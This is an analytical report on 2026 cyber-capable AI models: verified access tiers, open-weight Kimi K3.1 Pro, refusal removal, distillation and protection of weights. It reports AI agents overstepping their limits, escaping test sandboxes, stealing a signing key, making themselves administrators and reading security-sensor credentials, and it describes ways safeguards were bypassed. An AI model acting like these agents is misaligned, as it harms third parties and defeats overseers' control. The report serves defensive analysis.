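| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work and programming | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Assessing flaws, analysing malware, taking apart compiled programs, testing patches | Looser classifiers that still block stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking third parties |
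| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group, initially defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on live systems to test their defences | Stronger identity checks, monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses |

GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less.

OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a working exploit and offers a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the middle level, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still declines to use the exploit on a live web address, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack. The refusal at the middle level restricts the model more than the user, who already has the exploit file and can run it without help.

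Approved users still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI prohibits copying out data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. It also warns that permissive models may be unavailable or restricted for customers whose data it does not retain. The same applies to developers who use the models through another company's platform, because OpenAI may not be able to see who is using them or why.

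OpenAI now takes applications under the name Daybreak, which also covers its security products. Applicants identify their organisation, disclose any government work, describe their professional use and agree to answer further questions before and after approval. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that these measures won't prevent all misuse and says they work together with its other safeguards.

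### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic gave access to fewer users and left a larger gap between what they and everyone else could use. When it announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it limited access to what The Star describes as a small number of trusted organisations, because the model might give malicious hackers an advantage. Mythos 5 was similarly restricted. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reports that users needed clearance and had to be partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme, while GPT-5.6 Sol was widely available.

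OpenAI loosens its safeguards by degrees, whereas organisations admitted to Mythos 5 got a model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable. Keeping the group small makes it easier for Anthropic to know its partners well and follow up problems with each of them. But fewer safeguards remain if Anthropic has misjudged a partner, and defenders outside the group don't benefit from the stronger model's looser restrictions.

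### What an identity check predicts

Verified access assumes that knowing who people are helps predict what they will do, and it usually does. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who want to use a model for security work is an attacker, and that a check approves 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. About 1 in 1,800 approved users would then be an attacker, or about three in 5,000.

Verifying users' identities also restores deterrence by punishment, because a verified user who misuses the model can lose their job or face prosecution. This should discourage most professionals, but not someone using false identity documents.

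Authorisation is the harder problem, because a person can be who they claim to be and still have no permission to attack a particular network. A penetration tester may have permission to test clients' networks but want to attack another company over a grudge. OpenAI says that before it can broaden access, it needs confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check establishes only the first of these. In OpenAI's example of a live attack, the prompt gives a web address but no evidence that the user may test it, so protection has to come from account limits or monitoring.

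### Stolen access

An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because it has weaker safeguards. Criminals already steal and trade access to Claude, and the hacktivist in Anthropic's September threat report operated for a month using stolen keys. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, people also used it without authorisation.

Even a low rate of account theft matters in a large programme. If each of 5,000 accounts has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the expected number of thefts is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. In this invented example, stolen accounts would be expected to outnumber the three attackers who got through the identity check.

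Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting. Organisations can instead attest that their staff sign in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key that works only on the genuine website, but this attestation is only the organisation's own word. These rules are a sensible defence against stolen passwords, but the ShinyHunters affiliates often bypassed the login by stealing tokens that software uses after someone has logged in.

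Monitoring has to catch the remaining cases. This is difficult when an account is normally used for work on exploits and malware, because a thief's requests may look much like the owner's. A sudden change of targets would be a better clue than the content of the requests, provided the company records the account's expected targets.

### Getting in before the attack

Hugging Face, a well-known AI company with its own security team, was not in Trusted Access when the agents attacked. On 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company. Hugging Face could then use OpenAI's models to improve its defences, but it had needed them earlier, during the investigation.

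For this reason, Lee argues in the SANS article that defenders can't rely on an exception process as a fallback and need a model they have already tested. He helped write the post-mortem he recommends and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm, but the timing supports his argument. If an application takes a week and an attack takes three hours, verified access helps only defenders who applied before the emergency.

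Small organisations are the least likely to have done so. A hospital or water utility may have nobody whose job is to apply, let alone to run agents afterwards. OpenAI says it wants to admit legitimate defenders of every size, using objective criteria and automated checks, and individuals can get verified without belonging to a large company. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The training and support may matter more than the discount, since even a free model is of little use to an organisation with no one to run it. A programme like Glasswing, which works through selected partners, helps small defenders mainly when those partners fix widely used software.

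Critics of restrictions say this trade is a bad one. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that determined hackers will obtain comparable models anyway, so limits at best delay them and at worst leave defenders behind. This argument undervalues delay. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos-class models in the nine months its September report covered, and defenders can fix many flaws in that time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window". But if restricting a model is meant to give defenders a head start, a legitimate defender loses some of that head start with each month spent outside the programme.

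### A trusted user's agent

A provider that loosens safeguards for a trusted person also loosens them for that person's AI agent. Verifying that a hospital's security engineer is honest doesn't show whether the engineer's agent will stay inside the hospital's network when it gets stuck on a task.

The users involved in the July 2026 incidents were OpenAI, AISI (part of the British government), and a security company working with Anthropic, all of which would pass any identity check. All three had a legitimate purpose for running models with reduced safeguards. Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, was available only to Anthropic's trusted partners.

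A simple model shows how the two risks interact. Let u be the chance that an account's user attempts an attack, a the chance that the agent attempts one unasked, and f the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The chance of a successful attack is then roughly

(u + a) × f

With the invented figures above, u is 1% without an identity check and 0.056% with one. If a is 0.1% and strict safeguards let through 5% of attempts, an unverified account has a 0.055% chance of an attack. If the provider verifies the user and removes the safeguards entirely, the chance rises to 0.156%, nearly three times as high. The risk from people hardly changes, because the check makes up for the missing safeguards. Almost all of the increase comes from the agent, whose behaviour the check does not affect. If the provider instead verifies the user and keeps enough safeguards to stop 70% of attempts, the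 chance falls to 0.047%, slightly below the original 0.055%.

The real values are unknown, but a is probably higher for approved users than for the public. Approved users give their agents hacking tasks, which is where nearly all the known incidents began, and may also leave the agents running for a long time. However, the July tests had fewer protections than OpenAI's middle level, which still blocks attacks on third parties. If those blocks work as intended, they should stop these attacks whether the agent starts them on its own or the user asks for them.

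GPT-5.5-Cyber leaves more decisions to the agent. In OpenAI's example, its planned workflow is to build a list of targets from the web address, try the exploit on them and record the output of the machines it compromises. To build that list, the agent must judge which machines belong to the client. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same kind of judgement in Irregular's exercise and attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's.

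OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a system that keeps "trusted access and action under human control". The 2026 student competition showed how loose that control can be, even when professional hackers run the agents. Dan Borges found that an agent had begun installing malicious software on his own computer as a way to learn what the software did. While David Cowen was out at lunch, an agent detected new software on a defending team's machine, looked up its default password, broke in and passed the password to the other agents. The competition's rules allowed this, and Cowen was delighted. On a client's network, an agent acting on its own in this way could break into a supplier's system before anyone came back to check on it.

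Verified access would be safer if it were limited to a list of systems as well as to a person. The provider or the customer could restrict the agent's network connection to those systems and give the list to the monitor, much as Anthropic now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models. This would restrain a dishonest user, someone using stolen access, and an agent that strays beyond its assigned targets. It suits a penetration test, where the client has already agreed in writing what the tester may attack. It is less useful for malware analysis, which needs no outside target. For that work, the provider could loosen the classifiers and give the agent no internet connection.

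## Kimi K3.1 Pro and models whose weights are public

Account checks, bans and classifiers work only when users reach a model through a company. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without going through one. This let Hugging Face's team use GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in at the company, but it is just as useful to attackers. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing cyberattack material from its training to make it worse at hacking. On three simulated networks, the model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted partners.

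### What a download leaves behind

| Safeguard | What happens to it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds some |
| Account checks and bans | Gone, though a company that hosts the model for others can have its own |
| Monitoring | Gone, unless the user or host sets it up |
| Harness, instructions and sandbox | The user chooses them |
| Refusal training | Travels in the weights, but the user can train it away |
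| Gaps left by removed data | Travel in the weights, but the user can try to fill them |

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's previous model both on Moonshot's own service, with its filter active, and on another company's machines, which ran the official weights without a filter.

Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. So a lone hacktivist is more likely to use a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and close accounts much as Anthropic does. But customers can switch hosts or rent servers and run the model themselves, and a state group can buy its own hardware.

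A provider also can't take back weights once it has released them. For this reason, Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models itself, recommends staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for less than two weeks before releasing the weights, which is long enough for a few outside tests but not for defenders to fix much.

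### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data (a stage between general pre-training and the final training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

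Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to run code of its choice on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the gain:

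(81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.83

The removal doubled the failure rate over three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can partly compensate by trying more times. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the unfiltered version would succeed on about 54% of single attempts and the released version on about 43%. The released version would then need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered version's success rate over three. Some of the tasks the released version failed may be beyond it however many times it tries, so the removal could hinder attackers more than this estimate suggests.

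The effect was small partly because Moonshot was building on a finished model. Removing data from the later stages of training could limit what K3.1 Pro added, but not what K3 already knew. Another reason is that ordinary programming teaches much of the same skill, since an agent that can follow how a large program handles memory can also find mistakes in how it does so. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had argued in February that filtering data would disappoint for this reason. It attributes the danger mainly to general reasoning and code writing rather than memorised exploits.

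It is harder to tell how much the removal reduced ordinary coding ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. The model improved at coding overall, but these comparisons leave out the unfiltered version, which is needed to measure the effect of the removal. If the loss was small, Moonshot could perhaps have removed more, though the loss would probably have grown quickly if going further meant cutting into general code.

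Maier reports that Moonshot does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it considers K3.1 Pro a weaker hacker than closed models released three or more months earlier. This stated aim is more modest than making the model safe. Moonshot also believes open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. A rule like this ties the limit on open models to what rivals have released, so it does not cap how dangerous they can become. When closed models become better hackers, the rule lets open ones follow three months later, even if nobody has fixed the flaws they can find.

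### Whether the gaps and refusals last

The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 6.9 billion parameters without text about biological threats. After 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, these models still knew less about the threats than models trained on unfiltered data. However, the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would after a web search.

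This is encouraging for facts that are hard to find, but less so for hacking, because exploits and manuals are easy to find online. Zhuo and colleagues make the same point about agents, which can gather information while they work. K3.1 Pro may not need to, since it did well on AISI's test networks, which had no internet connection.

An attacker can also retrain the model to hack. OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the model on capture-the-flag challenges to make it as good at hacking as possible. The retrained model was still worse at hacking than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. The test was useful because it measured how well the model could hack after retraining, not just as released.

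The reassurance doesn't apply to a much stronger starting model. Moonshot's 81% is for the model as released, but the unfiltered version reached 90.5% from the same base, so the base can reach at least that. Moonshot used far more computing power than most attackers have, but it was training for hundreds of kinds of work, and an attacker could train for just one.

Refusal training is usually the easier safeguard to remove. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which retraining on a small dataset was enough to break it, and volunteers already publish copies of popular models with the refusals stripped out. Those copies are not always better hackers. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, ran four small open-weight models and a stripped copy of each on 30 tasks that involved finding and confirming flaws:

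| Model | Success, original | Success, stripped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Higher than the copy | The copy could not use the tools properly |

Something besides refusals must explain part of why the larger Gemma model hacked better once its refusals were removed. The original almost never succeeded, but it never visibly refused, and the copy with refusals removed was also better at ordinary coding. The Llama copy suggests that crude methods of removing refusals can damage a model. None of the models solved the hardest tasks, so the study provides little evidence about whether removing refusals would improve a model that is already good at hacking.

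K3.1 Pro has few safeguards to remove. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model refused none of AISI's attack tasks and needed no jailbreak.

### Five months behind

AISI tracks how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

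Kimi K3 came out that same month and was clearly behind the most capable models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Even so, K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

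The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for K3's weakness. It reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained K3 on Fable's best outputs. Fable's classifiers pass most hacking requests to a weaker model, so a model trained on its outputs would learn to program better than it learned to hack. K3's scores fit this explanation but don't prove that Moonshot distilled Fable. If the explanation is right, a closed model's classifiers also delay hacking skills in the open models that imitate it, but only until their developers find another source of those skills. Moonshot appears to have found one in K3.1 Pro's extra training.

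By December, however, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported similar results for the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. One of them, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with real-time antivirus on every machine and the weaker login methods turned off. K3.1 Pro took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better, since three successes out of ten would be unsurprising for a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

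Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro's weights date from November, so the gap was about five months, which is within AISI's July estimate. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while open models have become more skilled. Closed models have also improved. Both Astra models have solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished.

The release of K3.1 Pro changed more than a gap measured in months suggests. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards to run the comparison, while Faisal (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that K3.1 Pro ran as released. Until late October, an outsider who wanted hacking skill at this level had to get past a closed model's safeguards or steal a partner's access. Moonshot then offered K3.1 Pro to anyone through its own service, and since November anyone with enough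 hardware has been able to run the model without Moonshot.

### Whether defenders must build hacking agents

Zhuo and colleagues think attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that safeguards on models can't prevent them. Skilled hackers are scarce, so attackers have had to choose between a few valuable targets and crude attacks on thousands. An agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small victims, and since an attempt costs little, the attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. Safeguards don't change these economics for someone who controls the weights. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need hacking agents of their own to predict where the attacks will succeed.

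The premise about cost has become more convincing since February. Faisal puts the cost of a successful K3.1 Pro run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same and three in ten succeed, each takeover costs about $140, far less than criminals demand from even a small company. Simulated networks are easier to take over than many real ones, but some victims would still be worth attacking at a hundred times the price.

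The claim that safeguards fail is right about open-weight models but too sweeping about closed ones. Joshua Saxe, the security researcher who wanted OpenAI's test cut off from the outside world, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams will watch and block them. Yet Russian-speaking spies, ShinyHunters affiliates and several other groups used Claude in the year to August 2026, presumably because it worked better than the open models available to them. Nobody knows how many other attackers avoided closed models as Saxe expected, but those who chose Claude were exposed to its safeguards. Attackers have less reason to choose it as open models catch up.

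A safeguard that fails after five months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Suppose a new closed model can find a large stock of flaws, and an open model able to find the same flaws follows g months later. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still open when the attackers arrive is

2^(−g/h)

With a five-month gap, about 18% of the flaws remain if their half-life is two months, and 56% remain if it is six months. The delay therefore helps a browser maker that patches quickly far more than a factory with old controllers that nobody updates. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to target such neglected systems.

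Defenders seem to be using the time, but the work is straining them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge in disclosures of critical flaws, which people called "Black October", and a report that emergency responders were overstretched. Lambert takes the strain as evidence that the system is working, because more people are now trying to patch the internet. That seems fair for October, but the strain also suggests that the number of people who can fix flaws may limit what defenders gain more than the number of months they have.

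Patching also addresses only part of an intrusion. Once inside a network, an agent can get far with stolen passwords and careless settings, and K3.1 Pro sometimes bypassed the defences on ranges with patched machines. After the test, AISI advised investing in basic security controls, which a company can do without waiting for anyone to find a flaw.

The two sides start from different premises, but their recommendations overlap. To find flaws before the open models arrive, defenders need agents that can find and exploit flaws, and such agents are much of what Zhuo and colleagues recommend. A delay before those models arrive makes this work more valuable, because without the delay attackers would get the same agents on the same day as defenders.

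The difficulty is their plan for keeping such agents safe, which is to confine them to audited cyber ranges and pass on what they learn to agents that can only defend. But in July, agents got out of hacking tests run by organisations with every reason to contain them. The plan also relies on restricting access to a dangerous model, which Zhuo and colleagues say tends to fail because such models leak or other people rebuild them. Moonshot's experience also casts doubt on whether an agent can be purely defensive, because its model remained a strong hacker after the company tried to leave that skill out.

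### Attacks run on open-weight models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state group. Once on a victim's computer, the malware prompted an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to write commands for collecting system information and documents. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's service instead of running it themselves, so whoever hosted the model could in principle have noticed the requests and cut them off.

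A month later the security company ESET reported PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss through software for running models locally. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. It showed that the method works, but it had no victims.

The public record doesn't reliably show how common such attacks are. Most of what is known about GTG-1002 or the ShinyHunters affiliates' use of AI comes from Anthropic's logs. When attackers run their own model, the evidence has to come from the victim's machines, seized equipment or the code they leave behind. Google, for example, inferred from an exploit's textbook style that AI had helped to write it, but a careful attacker can remove such signs from the code. As more attackers move to open models, providers' misuse reports could show a decline in AI-enabled hacking even if it is increasing.

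### An agent on its user's own machine

Suppose an honest user downloads K3.1 Pro, gives it a command line and asks it to repair a company's website. The password has expired, and the agent starts guessing passwords on the hosting company's servers. With a closed model, the provider's classifier might block the command, and a monitor might end the session. With the downloaded model, Moonshot would not know about the guessing and could not stop it even if it knew.

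The model's training is the only part of Moonshot's protection still in place. The model's attacks on AISI's ranges are weak evidence about how well that training works, because AISI told it to attack them. A model can hack when instructed to and still stay within bounds otherwise. Tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which measure how often an agent oversteps when its task is blocked, would be more informative.

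If such a test found a serious fault, the fix would spread slowly because each user would have to choose to install any corrected version Moonshot published. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped all use of its research model within days of learning about the Hugging Face attack. Some users would also have retrained their copies before the fix came out. Anthropic's experiment with exploitable training tasks suggests that careless retraining could make an agent more inclined to break rules, so a criminal who trains a copy on hacking exercises may end up with an agent that also ignores the limits the criminal sets.

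The user is therefore the first person who could stop the agent, and needs to arrange a way to do so beforehand. Siddik recommends that testers list an agent's tools, credentials and routes to the outside network, test those routes before the run, keep records, and decide who can pause the work. The same steps suit a small business with a downloaded model, though few small businesses will take them unprompted. Harness makers could help by making strict permissions the default. Moonshot ran most of its benchmarks inside Claude Code, so an open model can work within limits that another company maintains, though a dishonest user would remove those limits.

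After that, stopping the agent falls to people who never agreed to deal with it. A hosting company or cloud provider might notice suspicious traffic and cut the machine off, or the target's owner might lock the agent out, as Hugging Face did in July. Neither can see the agent's reasoning or tell whether its user told it to attack.

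## Protecting model weights and a developer's own systems

Moonshot chose to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone running them can avoid the company's safeguards. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same, so every safeguard on a hosted model depends on the provider keeping control of the weights. A theft would also eliminate the months that defenders now have before open models catch up, because the thief would have the stronger model immediately, perhaps even before its release.

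Defenders can download K3.1 Pro and test it, but they might never learn that someone had stolen a closed model. However, someone who went to the trouble of stealing the weights would probably keep them private, so fewer people could use them.

### Four ways to lose control of a model

| What happens | What the other party gets | How the provider can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | The model itself | It can't |
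| Someone uses a restricted model without permission | Answers from the model | Close the route or disable the key |
| A rival trains its own model on masses of the model's answers (distillation) | A partial copy of the model's abilities | Ban the accounts, though the rival keeps the answers it has collected |
| An agent takes over the systems it runs on | Machines, credentials and possibly weights | Stop the agent, replace the credentials and rebuild the machines |

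Weight theft and distillation need different defences. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the original model's outputs without accessing the weights. Banning the rival's account can cut off those outputs, but it doesn't stop anyone from using weights they have already stolen.

### Strangers with access to Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a Discord group that collects information about unreleased models. The Next Web reports that they proved their access with screenshots and a live demonstration.

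One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group used this person's access and guessed where the model was. The guess relied on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the problem further back to LiteLLM, an open-source tool through which hackers had broken into Mercor. Even perfect security on Anthropic's own servers would not necessarily have prevented this.

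The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting attention. A request for a website contains nothing for a cyber classifier to flag, so to catch this kind of misuse, a provider has to check whether the account is authorized to use the model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* probably describes the same incident, since the month, the model and the involvement of contractors all match. Its account comes from Anthropic's August risk report. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

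Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of receiving a tip, but the contractors had already been using Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data. It could end the access by closing a route, which would not have worked if the contractors had copied the weights.

### The 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba

Developers often use distillation legitimately to make a small model that behaves like a larger one they own. Anthropic accuses several Chinese labs of covertly distilling Claude through accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba with high confidence, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

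Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba then turned the reasoning into training examples for its Qwen models. The reasoning is valuable because a model trained on it can learn how to work through a problem as well as the answer.

At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A programmer running several coding agents could plausibly send as many, so a rate limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have hindered legitimate customers. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

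Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek had got round an earlier protection that replaced Claude's raw reasoning with a coded reference. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which was another common way to extract that reasoning.

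The campaign most relevant to hacking came from Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China and makes the GLM models. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built capture-the-flag tasks from public records of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged that their safeguards were weaker.

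Cyber classifiers can help stop people from copying a model's hacking skill as well as from misusing it directly, but a rival can copy whichever strong model has the weakest safeguards. The protection is also incomplete because general reasoning carries over between subjects. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation helped a model gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about hacking. Moonshot had a similar problem when it tried to leave hacking out of K3.1 Pro's training.

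All these figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Its logs are good evidence of how many requests it received, but weaker evidence of how much the copying improved Qwen or GLM, because those models' performance also depends on the rest of their training.

Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't query. Restricting access is apparently the most effective defence against distillation, but it keeps out customers who would pay for the model.

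### OpenAI's agents become administrators

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July, an agent tampered with the package service that the sandboxes shared, so that a request for a trusted container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) would return an image the agent controlled. The agent was trying to get the machine it had been assigned to attack to run this image, which would have completed its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

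On 19 July agents got much further. In one run, they adapted a published exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw, escaped from a container and took full control of the host machine. In a separate run, agents using another unreleased model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone could read. The key still worked, apparently because OpenAI did not yet know that agents had stolen it. With it, the new agents could create valid credentials and make themselves administrators of the service.

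Agents also became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. The main events of that day were as follows (all times are UTC):

- 12:03: a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity.
- 14:43: agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
- 15:59: agents gained full control of a machine in the cluster.
- 16:48: an agent created an administrator account in the package service.
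- 17:34: an agent captured a flag with a working exploit, which was what the test had asked for.
- 17:37: responders began stopping the test.

These steps all came after the first alert, so a faster shutdown could have prevented them. An agent with the sensor credentials may be able to interfere with monitoring, though OpenAI doesn't report that any did. Agents also set up public connections that could have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to internet traffic. An agent could let in a human intruder this way without knowing it.

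OpenAI reports no access to model weights. The cluster belonged to the research environment where the agents' commands ran, and the models may have run elsewhere. The behavior OpenAI describes fits the agents' aim of passing the test and shows no sign that they wanted to copy themselves. But an agent that collects every credential it can find can put the weights at risk even if it isn't seeking them, because one of those credentials may give access to the weights.

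### What is known about attempts to steal weights

The best-known loss of model weights happened in 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online within about a week of their release to approved researchers. Since then, most of the public evidence about leading closed models has concerned attacks on other parts of the companies that hold the weights, rather than the weights themselves.

In October 2026 the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral used AI agents to look for flaws in Anthropic's systems under a bug bounty programme. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents found ways to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. They got in through business software made by other companies. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's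 own software, and that it never reached model weights, source code or users' conversations.

Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Cathedral considered the findings a national security warning. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated and had not disclosed everything it had done.

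Cathedral sells security tools, so it has an interest in an alarming result, and Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring one. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Salaries and internal messages are much less sensitive than model weights, but they could help a spy work out which employees have access to the weights and which might take a bribe.

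Yildirim reports a suspected case of insider spying, in which a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room and the FBI is exploring whether the engineer meant to pass information to the Saudi government. These allegations concern information in general, not weights in particular.

Neither case involved a reported theft of weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen them would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

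### Closing networks and removing access

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using so many autonomous agents that the usual controls could not keep up.

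Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing (permanent) access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also made internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate, so that an intruder inside the network can't control a service just by sending it a request. Anthropic also retired some shared internal services. OpenAI's agents later showed how useful a shared service can be to an attacker.

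Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This suits the protection of weights especially well, because weights are large. The time needed to copy them out is

t = S / r

where S is their size and r the speed of the connection. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, but at one byte per parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 2.8 terabytes. Copying that much takes about 8 hours at 100 megabytes a second and about 32 days at 1 megabyte a second. If the few permitted connections are slow, monitors have weeks to notice the theft. If nobody is watching, size is little protection: ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology company. Limits on speed also do nothing for small secrets. A signing key takes a fraction of a second to copy.

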